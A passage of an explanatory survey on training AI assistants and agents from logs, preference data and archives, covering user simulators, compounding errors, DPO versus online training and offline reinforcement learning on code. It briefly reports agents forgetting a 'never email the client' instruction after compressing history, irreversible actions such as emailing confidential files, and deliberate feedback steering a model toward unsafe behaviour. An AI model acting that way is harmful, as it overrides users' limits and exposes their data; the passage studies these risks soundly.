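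| Comparison | Chosen by people | Won on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the log-based simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained on the log-based simulator, against the role-playing one | 57.3% | 63.9% |
| Trained on the role-playing simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |

Training against the log-based simulator improved the assistant for real people, with a 95% interval of 54.3 to 61.8% for the first comparison. Role-playing produced no detectable improvement, although it raised the assistant's training reward considerably. The WildBench results probably favour the log-based simulator because the benchmark's requests also come from WildChat.

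Giving the role-playing model different personalities helped on WildBench, but using a larger model did not significantly improve results. A larger log-based simulator did help. The benefit was greatest in creative writing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on managing the conversation. The study with people covered only writing, so it provides little evidence about long tasks with tools.

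Naous and colleagues (October 2026) tried to obtain the reward from the simulator as well. Before each reply, their simulator writes the user's private thoughts and a rating from 1 to 5. For the training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed these thoughts and ratings from WildChat conversations. On 909 separate conversations that people had rated, the simulators' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models of the same sizes.

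A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4% of WildBench's criteria, up from 28.8%. It reached 39.8% when trained with a role-playing simulator and a separate judge instead. The new method used less than half as much computing, but its advantage in quality is small, and a language model graded the answers. Naous and colleagues compared the simulator's ratings with people's but did not ask people to use the trained assistants, so the evidence of improvement with real users still comes from the May study.

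### Privacy and consent

People put medical worries, work documents and other people's emails into these conversations. Suh and colleagues restricted their study to writing tasks partly to avoid collecting personal information. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot, but the people whose emails they pasted in had not agreed. Training on a user's own device, the setting Kongsilp had in mind, would keep the conversation on that device, though the adapted model might still retain parts of it.

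Training on everyone's conversations also lets a few people influence the model others use. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from a deliberate attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and they call for transparency and consent in collecting the data. Withdrawing consent is difficult because deleting a conversation does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

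## What fixed text cannot teach an agent

Conversation logs, archived code and forum votes are fixed before training starts. But an agent's own actions can take it into situations that nobody recorded, and the data don't show what to do there.

### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose an agent learns by imitating records of an expert's work and picks the wrong action in 1% of steps. If its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. The other 63% of the time, the outcome depends on whether it can recover. An expert who never edits the wrong file leaves no example of how to undo the edit. In the worst case, every step after the first error is also wrong. With error rate $\varepsilon$ and $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then

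$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)$$

which is about $T^2\varepsilon/2$ when errors are rare. For the 100-step task, the sum is 37 wrong steps. An agent that recovered immediately from each error would make only one on average.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives general bounds for a policy that imitates an expert over $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert met, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. If the policy instead errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if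 the expert takes over afterwards.

Their method for reaching this better bound is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The policy learns from the expert's own trajectories.
2. The policy attempts the task, sometimes with the expert in control of a share of the steps.
3. For every situation that came up, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. A program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

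The bound is linear only if the expert can undo the agent's mistakes. When an agent opens the wrong menu, an expert can close it in a step or two, so $u$ is small. If the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, nobody can undo that, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the bound becomes quadratic again.

DAgger also needs the expert labour that developers hoped to avoid by using text. Correcting a 100-step trajectory costs $185 at one minute per step and $111 an hour.

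### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, however the policy was trained. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse whole trajectories instead, for policies trained with the logarithmic loss that language models use for next-token prediction. They assume that some policy in the set $\Pi$ of possible policies matches the expert exactly, that the policy uses the same weights at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. After $n$ expert trajectories, the policy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most the order of

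$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. In a pass-or-fail task, $R$ is 1 however many steps the task takes, so the bound doesn't grow with length. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Without further assumptions about the policies, having an expert correct the learner's own steps cannot improve on this.

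In experiments, agents trained to imitate either a simulated walking robot or an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

Language-model agents are trained with the right loss and use the same weights at every step. The other assumptions are doubtful. Programmers write different code for the same task, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's behaviour varies and every step earns reward. A policy also can't match an expert who acted on information missing from the record, such as a phone call with a client.

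Experiments on robots suggest that compounding errors matter most when data are scarce. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that these errors had a significant effect when there were only 100 demonstrations. With more demonstrations, it mattered more whether the expert had acted on the current situation alone or also on what had happened earlier.

Language-model agents often make errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model found errors in 79% of trajectories by the small open model Qwen3-8B on one benchmark of multi-turn tasks and 96% on another. The agent had limited success in recovering from them. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that the longer a trajectory runs, the less agents' situations resemble those in the expert's records.

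Fixed data can teach an agent some recovery from errors if the data include mistakes and repairs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on trajectories of different lengths. Across 36 tasks, quadrupling the shortest trajectory length raised the number of successes in which the agent made an error and repaired it from 27 to 42, and the number in which it avoided the error from 42 to 54. The share of successes that involved a repair rose only from 39% to 44%, which could easily be chance, so the longer examples may have made the agents better overall, not specifically at recovery.

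The 37% figure is thus an illustration rather than a forecast. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes evidence that coding agents show warning signs before they fail, and that failures cluster at a particular stage. Clustering can make the simple formula too pessimistic. If half of all tasks carried no risk and the other half carried a 2% risk at every step, the average risk per step would still be 1%, but the agent would complete 57% of 100-step tasks without a mistake.

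### Responses missing from the data

Preference data have a similar gap, even when the task is a single response. A dataset's coverage is the range of responses it tells the policy about. Suppose a customer complains, and annotators preferred a $20 refund to a refusal. Nobody considered a $2,000 refund. These are two policies that training might produce:

| Response | Starting model | Policy A | Policy B |
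|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $20 (preferred) | 50% | 75% | 3% |
| Refuse (rejected) | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Refund $2,000 (not in the data) | about 0.0001% | about 0.0001% | 96% |

DPO assigns both policies the same loss because each makes the preferred response three times as likely as the rejected one. RLHF also computes a KL penalty on the policy's own outputs, which is about 0.13 for A and 13 for B. This penalty protects against B unless the reward model scores the $2,000 refund extremely high.

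*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. DPO has a performance guarantee only if the reference model gives reasonable probability to every response that any policy might produce. RLHF with bounded rewards needs this only for responses from policies near the reference model. This is a worst-case result. In practice, DPO starts from the reference model and moves gradually, so it rarely reaches a policy as extreme as B.

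A policy trained with DPO drifts from its reference model. HyPO reduces this drift by adding a KL penalty computed on new text from the policy, which nobody has to label. In Reddit summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%.

Demonstrations can also bring a policy closer to its preference data. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found that applying DPO directly to base models did little to improve their school mathematics. The base models often answered without working, whereas the preference data contained step-by-step solutions. Using less than 10% of the data budget for demonstrations before DPO raised scores on mathematics and similar tests by 15 to 20%.

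Coverage is much harder for agents. An agent with three possible actions at each step can follow 59,049 different sequences in ten steps and about 3.5 billion in 20. No archive will contain more than a tiny fraction of them, so the policy has to generalise to the rest.

### Fixed against fresh outputs

Experiments from 2024 onwards compared offline training on a fixed preference dataset with online training, in which the policy keeps producing new outputs for a reward or preference model to judge. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same loss for both and changed only where the responses came from, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They replaced human raters with a model of 11 billion parameters and trained policies of 770 million. On all four datasets, the best online policy beat the best offline one, and online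 training generally did better at the same distance from the starting model.

They then tried to explain the gap between online and offline training. They saved every output from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the result. Its training data had the same coverage as the online policy's, but it did little better than ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. Training on better responses did not help much either. Policies trained on comparisons between outputs of the strong final online policies remained far worse than those online policies.

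Coverage therefore explains how offline training can go wrong, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Offline data did work better when the responses came from a policy close to the one being trained. The models were small even for 2024, and a model judged which response won each comparison.

The advantage of online training is puzzling, because the reward model learns from the same fixed preferences as the offline policy, and sampling more outputs adds no human judgement. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online and offline training should give equally good policies if training is perfect and the reward model and policy can represent the same functions.

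Their experiments on Reddit summaries contradicted this. Online and offline training both used DPO, the same human preferences and the same starting model. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new preference pair. Online training beat offline training and also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training made almost no difference, so the quantity of generated data did not explain the gain.

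Swamy and colleagues propose that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. On their account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited preferences, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule. In offline training, the policy has to learn the harder skill, writing, directly from the same data. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

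If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. They tested this with two-word summaries, where online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the preferences with a score for how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human summary. Judging by this score requires the human summary, and a model that has it can simply copy it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test. These results fit the explanation well, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out other contributing causes.

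Swamy and colleagues also point out that the classic reason for online training, learning to recover from mistakes, doesn't clearly apply to a model that writes a single answer and can't delete tokens. It may apply better to an agent, which can often go back and correct a file. They predict that online training will have a larger advantage on agents' tasks because these require longer-range planning, but they base this prediction on their own explanation of why online training helps.

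*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives some indirect support. It measures Pass@K, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of $K$ attempts. Earlier studies of single answers had found that reinforcement learning did not let a model solve problems beyond those the base model could solve with enough attempts. For agents taking many turns, the trained model stayed ahead as the number of attempts increased. But the comparison is with an untrained model, so it doesn't show that offline training on the same tasks would have done worse.

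### What people leave out of text

A larger archive would improve coverage, but each document would still leave out some information. The record of a bug fix usually contains the final code and a short message, but rarely the versions the programmer tried first or what would have happened if she had released one of them.

More text can often supply rejected drafts and their consequences. CodeNet, a public collection of about 14 million solutions to some 4,000 programming problems, includes failed submissions and records whether each gave wrong answers, crashed or ran out of time. Edit histories and agents' logs can provide similar material. But even a complete history shows only the consequences of the actions people took. If engineers restart a server only after checking the backups, and the check isn't in the log, an agent trained on the log may learn that restarting is safe.

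A model can only partly recover the reasons for people's decisions from fixed text. Code reviews, court judgments and laboratory notebooks explain many decisions, but people sometimes write these explanations afterwards to persuade others. Training a model to find reasoning that leads to a known answer doesn't solve this, because several lines of reasoning, including bad ones, can lead to the same answer.

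Some skills are tacit, meaning that people have them but cannot put them into words. An editor may know that a paragraph is too slow without being able to say why. A model could learn some of this skill from thousands of paragraphs shown before and after editing. It is less likely to learn how a nurse notices that a patient looks unwell, because her notes record her conclusion but not what she saw. More notes of the same kind would not help, though images or video might.

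An agent cannot learn from fixed text what a particular user wants when the request leaves it open, as with the folder of holiday photographs. More text might show that 70% of people want near-duplicates deleted, but an agent that always deletes them would be wrong for the other 30%. It has to ask the user, or learn from what the user has already said or done.

Even an instruction from the user can disappear during a long task. Agents often compress their history to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* describes how this can remove safety constraints that haven't come up since the start. A summary may keep what the agent needs to finish its work but omit "never email the client", because that instruction seems irrelevant until the agent is about to send the client an email.

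### Learning from the better parts of old data

A policy can learn from a fixed dataset of mixed quality without copying its worst examples. Offline reinforcement learning attaches rewards to recorded behaviour and trains the policy to favour what worked. In a simple version, a classifier or a scoring rule grades each recorded response, and training uses only the responses that score higher than the model would be expected to score on that prompt.

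For long tasks, offline reinforcement learning can in principle combine parts of different trajectories. If one agent found a bug quickly but repaired it badly, and another found it slowly but repaired it well, the policy could learn the first agent's search and the second's repair. This works only if the two trajectories pass through similar situations, so the data's coverage still matters. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point about multi-turn data and proposes adding synthetic trajectories and learning how much weight to give each one.

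Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried a version of this on the Python solutions in CodeNet. The rewards came from recorded test results:

| Recorded result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passed all tests | +1.0 |
| Failed tests | -0.1 |
| Ran out of time | -0.5 |
| Crashed | -0.6 |
| Did not compile | -1.0 |

The training data consisted of groups of four solutions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect solution in each, and advantages were calculated as in GRPO. If a group contains one solution that passed, one that failed its tests, one that crashed and one that did not compile, their advantages are +1.57, +0.10, -0.57 and -1.10. The solution that failed its tests has a slightly positive advantage because the two worse solutions pull the group's average reward below its own, so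 training makes a wrong program a little more likely.

These are the percentages of problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved at the first attempt on a benchmark with three levels of difficulty:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 |

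Fine-tuning worked better on the easiest problems, and offline reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest. With ten attempts per problem, the share of competition problems solved rose from 8.2% to 11.5% after offline reinforcement learning but fell to 6.3% after fine-tuning. On a separate set of simple problems, neither method improved the 7-billion-parameter model. The competition scores are so low that a few problems could change the comparison, and Wu and colleagues did not search systematically for the best settings.

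Training took less than 30 hours on one GPU because the policy generated no outputs and no code had to be run. But it relied on the contest organisers having already written the tests and run them on every submission. An archive of essays or moral advice has no such results, so somebody would have to build a classifier or have a judge grade it. That grader could make the same mistakes as one used in online training, though the policy would have less opportunity to exploit them because it could not submit new outputs.

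Old data also have an advantage over the policy's own attempts. If a policy never solves a problem, its attempts contain no success to reinforce, but an archive may contain someone else's solution. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this case for learning from other sources, which can show a model behaviour it does not yet reliably produce.

Several recent methods therefore mix old and new data. *COBALT* (2026) collects coding trajectories in advance, cuts them at various points, and has the current policy write only the next step. This avoids rerunning the whole task during training, but the policy can only start from points that earlier runs reached. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* has the learner begin a task and an expert model finish it. The resulting examples show how to continue after the learner's mistakes, but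 producing them requires running both models and having an expert good enough to recover from those mistakes.
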